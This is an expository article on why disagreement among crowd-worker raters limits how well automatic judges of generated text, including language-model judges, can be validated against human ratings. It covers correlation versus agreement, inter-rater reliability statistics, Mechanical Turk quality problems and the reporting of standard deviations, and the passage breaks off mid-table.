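# How disagreement among crowd workers limits the automatic evaluation of generated text

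## How human ratings became the yardstick for automatic judges

Automatic evaluation of generated text uses a program, called an automatic judge, to score the summaries, translations, dialogue replies and other text that language systems write. Some judges count the words a text shares with a human-written model answer, while others prompt a large language model for a grade. Researchers test a judge by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same texts, usually the average of several people's ratings. The raters are often crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online. They disagree with one another, so the average contains some error, which limits how closely a judge can match it.

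People rated machine-generated text before programs did. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee that advised the US government on machine translation, published a study in which trained judges scored translated sentences for intelligibility and for fidelity to the original. Its researchers advised using at least three or four raters. Such ratings were slow and expensive, and developers wanted a formula they could rerun after every change to a system. BLEU, introduced in 2002, counts the word sequences that a machine translation shares with human translations, and ROUGE applied a similar idea to summaries in 2004. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) follows the development of automatic evaluation from these metrics through ones that compare numerical representations of meaning, such as BERTScore (2020), to language models that act as judges. Nearly every metric in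 its overview was introduced with a reported correlation with human judgments, but the tasks, datasets and types of correlation varied so much that the figures can't be compared directly.

### The validation procedure

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, set the procedure out formally (NLG stands for natural language generation). A concrete case is easier to follow. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, built a collection of rated news summaries that researchers still use to test new judges, and they went about it like this:

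1. Systems generate texts. Sixteen summarization systems each summarized the same 100 news articles, which gave 1,600 summaries. Each text that people rate is an item, and N is the number of items.
2. Several people rate every item from 1 to 5 on named criteria. The criteria were coherence (the sentences build into an organized whole), consistency (the source article supports every statement), fluency (each sentence is well formed) and relevance (the summary keeps to the important content). Five crowd workers and three people who had written about summarization rated each summary. K is the number of ratings per item.
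3. The researchers average the ratings, one criterion at a time. The people whose ratings go into an item's average are its panel, and the average is the panel mean.
4. The automatic judge scores the same items.
5. The researchers correlate the list of judge scores with the list of panel means.

Rating criteria vary by task. For replies to hate speech, for example, researchers may ask how clearly a reply opposes the hateful message. The choice of raters also matters. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) found that the same automatic judge can look good when compared with one panel of raters and useless when compared with another.

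### Spread and correlation in a small table

Five texts are enough to illustrate the statistics behind the last step. In this invented example, three people have rated the texts for fluency, and an automatic judge has scored them from 0 to 100.

| Text | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Panel mean | SD of the ratings | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
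| C | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 40 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 100 |

Text C's ratings are 1, 3 and 5, which average 3. Their variance is the sum of their squared distances from that average, divided by one less than the number of ratings, so (4 + 0 + 4) / 2 = 4. Dividing by one less corrects for measuring the distances from an average calculated from the same ratings. The standard deviation (SD) is the square root of the variance, here 2, and is measured in rating points. This is a within-item SD because it describes how different people's ratings of one item vary. The between-item SD is calculated the same way from the five panel means. Their squared distances from their average of 3 add up to 10, so the variance is 10 / 4 = 2.5 and the SD is about 1.6.

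A correlation coefficient condenses the match between two lists into one number between −1 and 1. Pearson's coefficient, r, measures how close the paired values come to a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is a panel mean, y is the judge's score for the same text, and the bars mark the averages of the two lists. The panel means lie −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 from their average of 3. The judge's scores lie −20, −30, −10, 0 and 60 from their average of 40. The products of the paired deviations add up to 190, and dividing by √(10 × 5,000), about 224, gives an r of 0.85. If the judge had scored text E 50 instead of 100, r would have risen to 0.90, although the order of the five texts would have stayed the same.

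Spearman's coefficient, ρ, is Pearson's formula applied to ranks, so it doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores. The panel ranks the texts A, B, C, D, E from worst to best. The judge swaps A and B but otherwise agrees, so ρ is 0.90 whether text E scores 50 or 100. Kendall's coefficient, τ, is calculated from pairs. Five texts make ten pairs, and the judge orders nine as the panel does and one the other way, so τ is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.80. A common variant, τ-b, adjusts the divisor for ties. Short rating scales produce many ties. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Correlation* that if raters place 100 texts on a five-point scale, at least 20 texts must share a value. How well rank coefficients work with that many ties is disputed.

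The same judge and panel have produced correlations of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.80, and none of these is the single correct figure, because the choice of coefficient depends on whether the size of a difference should count. The organizers of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, switched to Pearson for comparing whole systems in 2014, according to *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020). Many of the competing systems had almost the same score, and rank coefficients heavily penalize a metric for reversing the order of two such systems.

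Researchers must also choose whether to compare scores by item or by system. An item-level comparison correlates the judge's scores with the panel means, using one pair per text. A system-level comparison first averages both sets of scores over each system's texts, then correlates those averages, using one pair per system.

Correlations tend to be much higher at the system level, because averaging partly cancels out errors on single texts. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that in translation data from 2018, BLEU correlated above 0.9 with human scores across systems but below 0.5 across single segments. Fabbri and colleagues also compared metrics with the experts' ratings at the system level. ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, had a Kendall correlation of 0.25 for coherence and 0.53 for consistency. When Gao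 and colleagues ranked 32 metrics on the same summaries, every change of correlation coefficient or grouping altered the ranking.

### Agreement is more than correlation

Suppose another judge, using the panel's 1-to-5 scale, gave texts A to E the scores 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5. All three coefficients would equal 1, but the judge would match the panel only on text E and would overrate text A by two points. Correlation measures whether two lists of scores rise and fall together, whereas agreement requires them to contain the same numbers. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus* that human raters can also correlate perfectly while one is always more generous than the other.

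*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared average human and automatic scores for several language models and found a Spearman correlation of 0.60, which could be due to chance (p = 0.28). The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.91 on a five-point scale. A constant offset doesn't affect which of two systems scores higher, but it matters if a product team releases only texts that score 4 or more. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore tests correlation and agreement separately. A judge must first reach a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with the human consensus. To pass as human-like, its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, must then fall within one standard deviation of the human average.

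Researchers also need to know how much the raters agree with each other, and they commonly use two statistics for ratings on a scale. One is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between people who rated the same text with the disagreement expected if ratings had nothing to do with the text. For numerical ratings, disagreement is usually measured by the squared difference. In the invented table, the squared difference averages 2.4 between two ratings of the same text and 6 between two ratings picked from anywhere in the table, so alpha is 1 − 2.4/6 = 0.60. Alpha would be 1 if the raters always gave identical numbers, and about 0 if two ratings of the same text were no closer than two picked at random. It can also be calculated when some ratings are missing, such as when no crowd worker rates every text.

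Fabbri and colleagues found an alpha of 0.49 among the crowd workers and only 0.41 among the three experts. The experts then rechecked the scores on which they differed most, while seeing each other's ratings, and alpha rose to 0.71. Some of that gain came from correcting plain mistakes, but some may have come from raters moving toward each other's scores, a risk that Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge.

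The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates what share of the variance in the ratings comes from real differences between the texts, rather than from differences between raters or chance. James lists six common versions, which differ in whether the raters are a random draw from a larger pool or the only raters of interest, and in whether the figure describes one person's rating or the average of several. Treating each text's three raters in the table as a fresh draw from the crowd gives an ICC of 0.64 for a single rating and 0.84 for the mean of three, because averaging cancels some of the differences between raters. Researchers usually validate automatic judges against averages, so an agreement figure for single raters understates how reliable those averages are.

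### Why the yardstick matters more now

For two decades, automatic judges were mostly formulas, and people often rated the output too. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of papers used a language model as a judge. In 2025, 46% did, while the share with any human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the language model's judgments against people's. Of the 433 papers that had both a language-model judge and human ratings, 179 never compared the two, though most of those 179 could have, because they had measured at least one criterion both ways.

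An automatic judge that agrees with human raters on one task may not agree with them on another, so it needs to be checked on each. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 language models as judges on 20 datasets of human judgments. On the datasets with graded ratings, the Spearman correlation between the ratings of OpenAI's GPT-4o and those of humans ranged from 0.17 for one set of translations to 0.82 for a set of worked solutions to math problems. Newer models have since replaced all 11, and some of the correlations would surely be higher today. Because the results varied so much across tasks, Bavaresco and colleagues recommend validating a judge separately for each use.

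When researchers do check language-model judges against human ratings, the results can look discouraging. In the papers that Yang and colleagues examined by hand, the median correlation between the judges and people was near or below 0.4 for both fluency and coherence. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how people rate language models they have worked with, three people and a language-model judge scored the same sample of participants' work. The judge's correlation with the three-person average was 0.575 for image generation, 0.171 for outreach messages and 0.156 for inventing acronyms.

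A correlation of 0.156 may mean that the judge is poor, but the coefficient alone cannot distinguish a weak judge from unreliable human ratings. When three people disagree about what makes a good acronym, three other people would not reproduce their average, and no judge can predict the part of it that is due to chance. Elangovan and colleagues regard some variation in human labels as almost impossible to avoid, and they consider it a legitimate part of the result for matters of perception, such as how readable a text is. Interpreting a judge's score therefore requires an estimate of the best score any judge could get when the human averages are themselves uncertain. A correlation of 0.4 for fluency, for example, is poor if the attainable maximum is 1 but respectable if it is 0.5.

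## Why crowd workers give the same text different scores

When most workers rate a text 4 and one rates it 2, the low score may come from a strict grader, someone who disliked this particular text, or someone who clicked without reading. Averaging several ratings reduces the effect of all three, but each has a different remedy, and a strict grader sometimes does no harm.

### The parts of a rating

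Statisticians separate the differences by writing the rating that person j gives to item i as a sum:

Yᵢⱼ = Tᵢ + Sⱼ + Rᵢⱼ + Eᵢⱼ

T is the item's true score, the average it would get from the whole population of raters. "True" is a statistical term here and doesn't mean the score is correct. S is the rater's general severity, or how far this person scores above or below other people across all items (strict raters have a negative S). R is the rater's reaction to this particular item, such as amusement at a sarcastic reply that most people find flat. E is momentary error, the part that would change if the same person rated the same text on another day.

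Suppose three workers rate the fluency of a reply to a hateful post, and the reply's true score is 3.2. The numbers are invented.

| | True score | Severity | Reaction | Momentary error | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 3.2 | −0.7 | −0.8 | +0.3 | 2 |
| Worker 2 | 3.2 | +0.5 | +0.6 | −0.3 | 4 |
| Worker 3 | 3.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.3 | 3 |
| Average | 3.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 | 3.0 |

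Researchers see only the last column. The panel mean is 0.2 points too low, but it is more accurate than most single ratings because the workers' errors partly cancel.

If raters work independently, averaging K ratings divides the variance of each kind of error by K, which reduces the error but never removes it for any finite K. For example, if severity has a variance of 0.3 across raters, reactions 0.4 and momentary error 0.3, a single rating has an error variance of 1, and the mean of five ratings has an error variance of 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.20.

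The effect of rater severity depends on whether the same people rate every item. If the same five people do, their average severity shifts all the panel means by the same amount. Rankings and correlations stay the same, so the error variance that matters for a correlation is only 0.14. If five new people rate each item, one item may get a lenient panel and the next a strict one, so the error variance is the full 0.20.

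| Part | More raters | Same raters for every item | New raters drawn at random for each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | Stays | Separates the items | Separates the items |
| Severity | Shrinks | Shifts all panel means equally | Adds noise to comparisons |
| Reaction | Shrinks | Adds noise to comparisons | Adds noise to comparisons |
| Momentary error | Shrinks | Adds noise to comparisons | Adds noise to comparisons |

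Real crowd studies usually fall between the two designs. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, collected story ratings on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for crowd work. Most workers rated only one or two stories, while a very few rated more than half. A strict worker who rates half of the stories lowers the mean scores of those stories but not of the others.

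Averaging scores cancels only the differences between workers in the pool. If nearly all of them misread a criterion in the same way, the misreading becomes part of the true score. This is one reason expert and crowd panels can measure different things.

Researchers can't tell a person's reaction to a text from a momentary error unless that person rates the text again. Karpinska and her colleagues asked two English teachers to rescore 60 cases on which the two had disagreed strongly. In about 20% of cases, a teacher contradicted their own earlier rating. The figure would probably be lower for ordinary stories, because these were the most disputed.

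### Vague criteria and different uses of the scale

Some reactions that look personal come from how the question is worded. Fabbri and colleagues used "fluency" to mean well-formed sentences. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, told their raters that it covered grammar, wording and readability. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018), in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, treated grammar as a separate criterion and used "fluency" for whether a sentence sounds natural. A reply that opens with "Ain't nobody asked you" would sound natural but fail a strict grammar test.

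Workers asked to rate "fluency" without a definition have to decide for themselves what it means. Their average score then mixes several qualities, in proportions that depend on who took the task. Raters can interpret even grammar differently. One teacher in Karpinska's study gave a story full of slang a high grammar score because the slang suited the prompt, while another gave it a low score because it broke the rules.

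Workers also attach different meanings to the same score. Of 45 papers that Karpinska and colleagues surveyed, 24 used a five-point scale, and 19 of those labeled only its end points, so workers had to decide for themselves what a 3 meant.

Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, give a clear example of raters differing in severity. Three experts had scored 5,822 image descriptions from 1 to 4. Their exact agreement beyond chance, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.52. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which measures how consistently two raters put pairs of items in the same order, averaged 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the third consistently scored higher than the second, and the second higher than the first. Gamma overstates agreement because it ignores ties, which are common on short scales, but much of this disagreement was still only about how generously to score.

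Workers also differ in how much of the scale they use. If one person uses the whole scale and another gives only 3s and 4s, the first will score good texts higher and bad texts lower than the second. Because this difference is not a constant shift, it falls under reactions in the formula and adds noise in both designs.

Li and colleagues tested whether a finer scale would help. They asked 12 graduate students to rate 150 items, 25 from each of six collections that included summaries, chatbot answers and toxic statements. Every student rated every item on three scales, 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, in random order, with sessions on the same material about a week or more apart. Six language models also rated the items. Li and colleagues analysed the ratings with the formula above, combining reactions and momentary error, and reported intraclass correlations (ICCs).

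| Scale | ICC, mean of 12 students | Implied ICC, one student | ICC between student mean and model mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.65 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.57 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.63 | 0.840 |

The column for one student follows from the column before it. On the 0–5 scale, 4.3% of the variance in the 12-person mean is noise. A single rating has 12 times as much noise variance, so the share of its variance that comes from the items is 0.957 / (0.957 + 12 × 0.043), or about 0.65.

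The choice of scale thus made little difference to how reliable the students' averages were, and a wider scale was not consistently better. For the summaries alone, the 12-person ICC was highest on the 0–100 scale (0.963, against 0.930 on 0–5), but for chatbot answers it was lowest on that scale. With 25 items in each collection, such differences could be due to chance. The experiment is also weak evidence about crowd workers who have to choose one of five buttons, because the students could give fractions on all three scales, so only the range of the numbers changed and not how finely people could grade.

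### Effort, expertise and context: the Mechanical Turk experiments

Karpinska and colleagues used the study design that was most common in their survey. They took 200 writing prompts from Reddit, each with a story written by a user, and generated more stories with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. All stories were at most 150 words long. Three workers, paid $0.20 a story, rated each one from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. Three English teachers later rated the same stories.

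The researchers tested whether the results would repeat by running the task on the same human-written stories on three days, each time with new workers who met the same requirements. On the first day, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.11 for likability to 0.27 for relevance. On the second day, it was between −0.04 and 0.02 for all four criteria, so the workers agreed no better than chance. Average likability rose from 3.37 to 3.73 between the first day and the second, and average relevance fell from 3.71 to 3.46 between the second day and the third.

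The workers also barely distinguished human stories from GPT-2's, unless they saw both together:

| Raters and presentation | Coherence, human / GPT-2 | Relevance, human / GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, one story at a time | 3.92 to 4.11 / 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 / 3.44 |
| Workers, both stories side by side | 3.83 / 3.39 | 3.49 / 2.70 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 4.38 / 3.73 | 3.82 / 2.54 |

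Low effort explains part of the disagreement. Amazon's timings were misleading because workers opened several tasks at once and the clock ran on all of them, so Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between one submission and the next. By this measure, one worker with an official average of 360 seconds per story took 22 seconds on average, with a median of 13. Workers whose median time was under 40 seconds gave 42% of the ratings on average, ranging from 20% to 72% across experiments. Removing these workers' ratings from the second day's data raised the average coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33.

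Workers who ignore the text, whether they click at random or give every story a 4, narrow the gap between the panel means of good and bad texts. Random clicking adds momentary error, but a worker who always gives a 4 adds none and would look perfectly consistent if asked to repeat the task. If 40% of a pool ignores the text, a true gap of 1 point among careful readers becomes 0.6 in the panel means, and recruiting more workers from the same pool will not restore it.

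Expertise also matters. The teachers saw each kind of story separately, as most of the workers did, yet they rated GPT-2 more than a point lower on relevance. Their average time per story rose from 70 seconds to 87 for GPT-2's stories, as they tried to work out what the author had meant, while the workers' average fell from 135 to 92. According to the survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), crowd workers tend to judge a text's form more than its content. The survey also cites evidence that they struggle to assess whether a summary is useful or repeats itself, though they can rate some other qualities adequately.

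A worker's score for a text also depends on what else the worker sees. The average relevance score of GPT-2's stories fell from 3.44 to 2.70 when workers saw the same stories beside human-written ones. Karpinska and colleagues suspect that workers who see one incoherent story after another become more generous. They did not test the effect of earlier stories, but the teachers' experience also suggests that those stories matter. All three teachers said that they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, and most MTurk workers had stopped long before that. If all workers see the items in the same order, such effects shift their scores in the same direction and do not average out. Shuffling the order separately for each worker turns these effects into random noise.

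GPT-2's stories quickly went off topic. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so raters have to detect subtler differences. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* reports that by 2022 some researchers had switched from crowd workers to experts for this reason.

### Workers who ask a language model

Since then, workers have also begun to save effort by using language models. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded participants' keystrokes, copying and pasting. They suspected a participant of using a model if the person copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted it. By this measure, 8% of 50 participants used a model on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, compared with 83.7% of 49 on MTurk. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated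 that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used a model for a summarization task.

Nobody knows how many of these participants used a model, and the measure covers written answers, not ratings. The closest evidence on ratings is that suspected users answered six of the survey's nine multiple-choice questions about experiences and opinions differently from everyone else. Xu and Malkin could not tell whether those answers came from a model or from careless clicking.

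Workers' use of AI is harder to detect when the answer is only a number. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers, and 44 had noticed AI-generated answers. Their most common clues were a recognizable AI writing style and unusually fast completion. A numeric rating has no writing style, and speed is an unreliable clue. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users took longer than the others, with a median of 607 seconds against 372, though that difference could be chance. That study also predates the wide availability of AI agents that can operate a web browser and click a rating button without pasting anything.

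Carelessness makes raters disagree more, but using the same model may make them agree more. If several workers put a text into the same chatbot, its output can influence all their ratings, and averaging cannot cancel the errors they share. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowd workers labeled texts for subjective tasks, some of them with a language model's suggestions on screen. The suggestions moved the workers' labels toward the model's. They did not make the workers faster, but they did make them more confident. A model also scored much higher against the assisted labels than against labels from unassisted people. If raters secretly consult a chatbot, their ratings could inflate an automatic judge's score in the same way, and their high agreement would make the data look more reliable than they are.

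### What screening and training can remove

Platforms let researchers restrict a task to workers with good records. Karpinska and colleagues tested such requirements step by step and found that requiring a 90% approval rate and 1,000 approved tasks had little effect. Also requiring workers to be in an English-speaking country raised alpha for grammar from 0.05 to 0.21, but the near-zero agreement on the second day was among workers who had met all three conditions. When the filter was raised to 99% approval and 10,000 approved tasks, 35% of the ratings still came from hurried workers. Approval rates are a poor guide to quality because the people who post tasks rarely reject bad work. Xu and Malkin required an approval rate above 98% on both platforms but still found suspected model users on MTurk.

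Attention checks are questions with an obvious answer, meant to catch people who aren't reading. Language models answer them easily, but some people who use a model for written answers apparently click through the other questions themselves. In Xu and Malkin's survey, excluding everyone who failed a reading comprehension question would have removed 33% of suspected model users and 9% of other participants.

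Blocking copy and paste on MTurk helped less than it seemed to. Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used a language model, and 29.4% now gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. On Prolific, they asked 50 people not to use AI and detected no cases. They had suspected only four of the 50 people in the original group of using it, so the drop could be due to chance.

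Training can give raters a common standard, but short training may not be enough. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked MTurk workers whether texts came from a person or a machine, and workers sometimes cited the same feature of a text as evidence for opposite conclusions. None of the three kinds of training tested significantly improved the workers' ability to spot machine text, and agreement stayed low, as the news site Synced (2021) reported. Discussion among raters can work better than training. Amidei and colleagues describe an earlier project in which three raters repeatedly discussed their criteria for judging computer-generated questions, until agreement on one of the five criteria reached 0.94. They warn that another group might settle on a different standard, and that such discussions are impractical with a crowd.

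Filters and checks therefore mainly address carelessness, while training and discussion address how harshly workers score and how they understand the criteria. Two careful, well-trained workers can still disagree about whether a reply is witty or rude.

### Whether raters should agree more

Amidei and colleagues tried to fix low agreement and came to disagree with the common view that it is a defect. They wrote guidelines for judging questions about a passage of text, tested them on volunteers, then revised and retested them. In the final round, seven people rated ten questions. Agreement was still below 0.67, a common threshold for discarding data, on every criterion, and it was as low as 0.11 on one.

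The discussions afterward showed why raters disagreed. Some British raters found "in what city" unnatural and wanted "in which city". Only raters who knew the television series *Doctor Who* could make sense of the scrambled question "How many Time incarnations can a Lord have?" One rater refused to assume that a book printed in Paris had also been published there. Amidei and colleagues traced such disagreements to taste, background knowledge, assumptions, inferences and attention to detail. They argue that most of this variety is inherent in language, and that guidelines strict enough to suppress it would reward systems for writing what the guidelines describe rather than what people find natural. They suggest an upper limit for agreement on each task, above which researchers should suspect that the instructions were too restrictive.

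The experiment was small, and two of its seven raters co-wrote the paper. One cause of disagreement it identified also looks more like error than a difference of opinion. Some raters approved a question about the "Palace of Four Windows" because they hadn't noticed that the passage called it the Palace of the Four Winds, so more attentive raters would have agreed with each other.

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue that researchers should remove the noise caused by unclear instructions, fatigue and slips, but keep disagreement that reflects differences in belief and experience, because it is informative. Clearer guidelines, practice rounds, shorter tasks and small pilot studies can reduce the noise. The right treatment of disagreement depends on the task. Counting how often a name appears has one correct answer, whereas judging whether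 a remark is sexist draws on each rater's own views. *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) also supports better study design. When people compared texts with one another on a continuous scale, their ratings were significantly more consistent than with traditional methods, so personal taste could not have caused all of the earlier disagreement.

The two sides are closer than the title *Agreement is overrated* suggests. Kraus and Kroll also warn against defining everything. They retell the story of a study of television violence whose researchers pursued high agreement so intently that their rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Amidei and colleagues accept that distraction and misunderstood guidelines cause some disagreement, and they expect each rater to be consistent even when raters differ from one another. Researchers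 can test this consistency by having workers rate some of the texts again after a break. A worker who gives a slangy reply a 2 both times probably has a stricter idea of fluency than the rest of the panel, and researchers can then clarify the instructions to see whether the criterion caused the disagreement. If the second score is a 4, haste or guessing is the more likely cause.

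## What the standard deviation beside a mean score measures

A results table usually summarizes workers' ratings as a mean with a number after a ± sign, such as 3.99 ± 1.24 stars for how firmly a set of replies opposes hate speech. The second number may measure how much the replies differed from one another or how precisely the researchers know the mean, though readers may assume it measures how much the workers disagreed.

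### Four quantities behind one symbol

In this invented example, three workers rate four replies to hateful posts from 1 to 5, once for opposition and once for fluency.

| Reply | Opposition ratings | Panel mean | SD | Fluency ratings | Panel mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 1 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 1 |
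| D | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |

The workers give each reply similar scores for opposition, although the replies range from feeble to forceful. All the replies are fairly fluent, but the workers disagree more about their fluency scores. The overall means are 3 for opposition and 4 for fluency, and four different numbers could follow the ± sign.

| Quantity | Formula | Opposition | Fluency |
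|---|---|---|---|
| Within-item SD | √[ΣᵢΣⱼ(Yᵢⱼ − Ȳᵢ)² / N(K − 1)] | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Between-item SD | √[Σᵢ(Ȳᵢ − Ȳ)² / (N − 1)] | 1.83 | 0.82 |
| SD of all ratings pooled | √[ΣᵢΣⱼ(Yᵢⱼ − Ȳ)² / (NK − 1)] | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Standard error of the overall mean | between-item SD / √N | 0.91 | 0.41 |

Yᵢⱼ is worker j's rating of reply i, Ȳᵢ is that reply's panel mean, and Ȳ is the mean of all the ratings. N is 4 and K is 3. Of the four SDs, only the within-item SD is larger for fluency than for opposition. Anyone who used one of the other three to measure disagreement would conclude that the workers disagreed mostly about opposition.

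Each text has its own within-item SD, so researchers have to combine them. The formula above averages the variances and then takes the square root. Averaging the SDs directly gives lower figures, 0.25 and 0.75. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), which evaluates speech translation for Nigerian languages, calculates the SD of the annotators' scores for each item, so 0 means perfect agreement. The SDs were high, which the paper attributes to people calibrating the 0–100 scale differently. A within-item SD therefore includes differences in how severely people score, even though these don't harm a ranking when the same people rate everything.

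The between-item SD is calculated from the panel means, so it leaves out most of the disagreement among workers. With three workers per text, the variance between panel means is on average the variance of the true scores plus a third of the error variance in a single rating.

The pooled SD is calculated from all NK ratings as one list, so it grows both when texts differ and when people disagree. With many texts, its square is close to the between-item variance plus (K − 1)/K of the average within-item variance, so the pooled SD can't be smaller than the between-item SD. It is smaller for opposition in the example because four replies are too few for the approximation. *Beyond Belief* (2026) reports a "pooled mean rating" of 3.142 with an SD of 1.269 for how trustworthy people found 180 generated texts. The wording suggests an SD of all the ratings, but 180 panel means could have the same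 SD.

The SD reflects how dispersed the data are, whereas the standard error indicates how precise the mean is (Habibzadeh, 2025, *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*). With 400 such replies instead of four, the standard error for opposition would fall from 0.91 to about 0.09, even if the workers disagreed just as much. Dividing the pooled SD by the square root of 12, the total number of ratings, would give 0.49, which is too low because three ratings of the same reply aren't independent evidence about replies in general.

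*An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025) uses standard errors to describe variability among reviewers. Seventeen practitioners of life cycle assessment, which estimates a product's environmental impact, reviewed answers from 11 language models. The number of reviews varied, so the researchers chose the standard error to adjust for that. Their formula is σ/√(n − 1), which equals the usual SD/√n if σ is calculated by dividing by n rather than n − 1. But this adjustment makes disagreement harder to compare, because if reviewers disagree equally about two models, the model with more reviews gets a smaller standard error.

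Unlabeled ± signs appear in other fields too. *Reporting the standard error of the mean*, an audit of journals in manual medicine, screened 189 articles in the *Journal of Manipulative and Physiological Therapeutics*. Nine didn't adequately define the ± sign, and five used the standard error inappropriately. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, tells authors in its paper checklist to state whether an error bar is an SD or a standard error and which source of variation it captures. Its examples of sources, such as how the data were split or how a model was initialized, come from experiments on models, not from human ratings. Naming the source of variation matters more for human ratings, because the label "SD" rules out only one of the four quantities.

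Confusing disagreement between raters with variation between answers can make an automatic judge look more reliable than it is. *Advancing Academic Chatbots* (2025) reports an average SD of 0.72 among human raters and 0.23 among language models for one question-answering system, and concludes that the models give more stable and repeatable evaluations. A low SD shows that the models agree with each other if they all scored the same answer, but a low SD across different answers shows only that most answers received similar scores. Testing repeatability requires having the same model score the same answer twice.

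### A study of replies to hate speech

*A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models* (Jones, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could grade counter narratives, which are replies that refute a hateful message and try to calm the exchange. Anti-hate organizations use them as an alternative to deleting posts. The test set had 180 pairs of a hateful message and a generated reply. Three systems generated 60 replies each: DialoGPT, an older dialogue model that the researchers trained on 4,003 examples, and ChatGPT and Vicuna, which received only a short prompt.

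Crowd workers on Mechanical Turk supplied the human scores because the researchers had no access to experts from anti-hate organizations. Workers needed a 95% approval rate and 1,000 approved tasks. They also had to read training material and pass a test that had them answer questions about the task and score practice replies. Thirteen people then completed at least one task. Each task paid $2.70 and was expected to take 15 minutes. Workers gave each reply one to five whole stars on five aspects, explained every score in writing and added an overall score. The researchers kept in touch with the workers and checked each score and explanation by hand.

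| Aspect | What the workers rated |
|---|---|
| Opposition | How much the reply contradicts the hateful message, whether or not its argument is effective |
| Relatedness | How closely the reply is connected to the message in context or meaning |
| Specificity | How well the reply counters the message's key ideas with focused arguments, reasoning and evidence |
| Toxicity | How rude, unreasonable or disrespectful the reply is; five stars mean no toxicity at all |
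| Fluency | Whether the reply is well written and grammatically correct |

One message declared that Muslims had no place in civilized Europe. DialoGPT's reply wrongly stated that only Jews and Hindus had more believers in the EU than Muslims. A worker gave the reply one star for opposition because it said only that Muslims were already there and didn't refute the claim that they didn't belong.

Jones and colleagues don't state how many workers rated each reply, but it was almost certainly three. They report one reply's average overall score as 2.33 stars, which requires three ratings or a multiple of three. Six ratings for each of the 180 replies would have cost $2,916, more than the $1,830 spent on the whole annotation, including bonuses and fees. At three ratings per reply, the 13 workers gave about 540 ratings, an average of 42 each. Different groups of workers therefore rated different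 replies, so differences in how harshly they rated added noise to comparisons between replies.

### Identifying the ± in the published scores

An appendix table in the paper gives the average scores with a ± figure for each.

| Aspect | DialoGPT | ChatGPT | Vicuna | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition | 2.76 ± 1.33 | 4.78 ± 0.35 | 4.44 ± 0.60 | 3.99 ± 1.24 |
| Relatedness | 3.22 ± 1.04 | 4.71 ± 0.54 | 4.54 ± 0.64 | 4.16 ± 1.02 |
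| Specificity | 1.88 ± 0.76 | 4.18 ± 0.72 | 3.98 ± 0.86 | 3.34 ± 1.3 |
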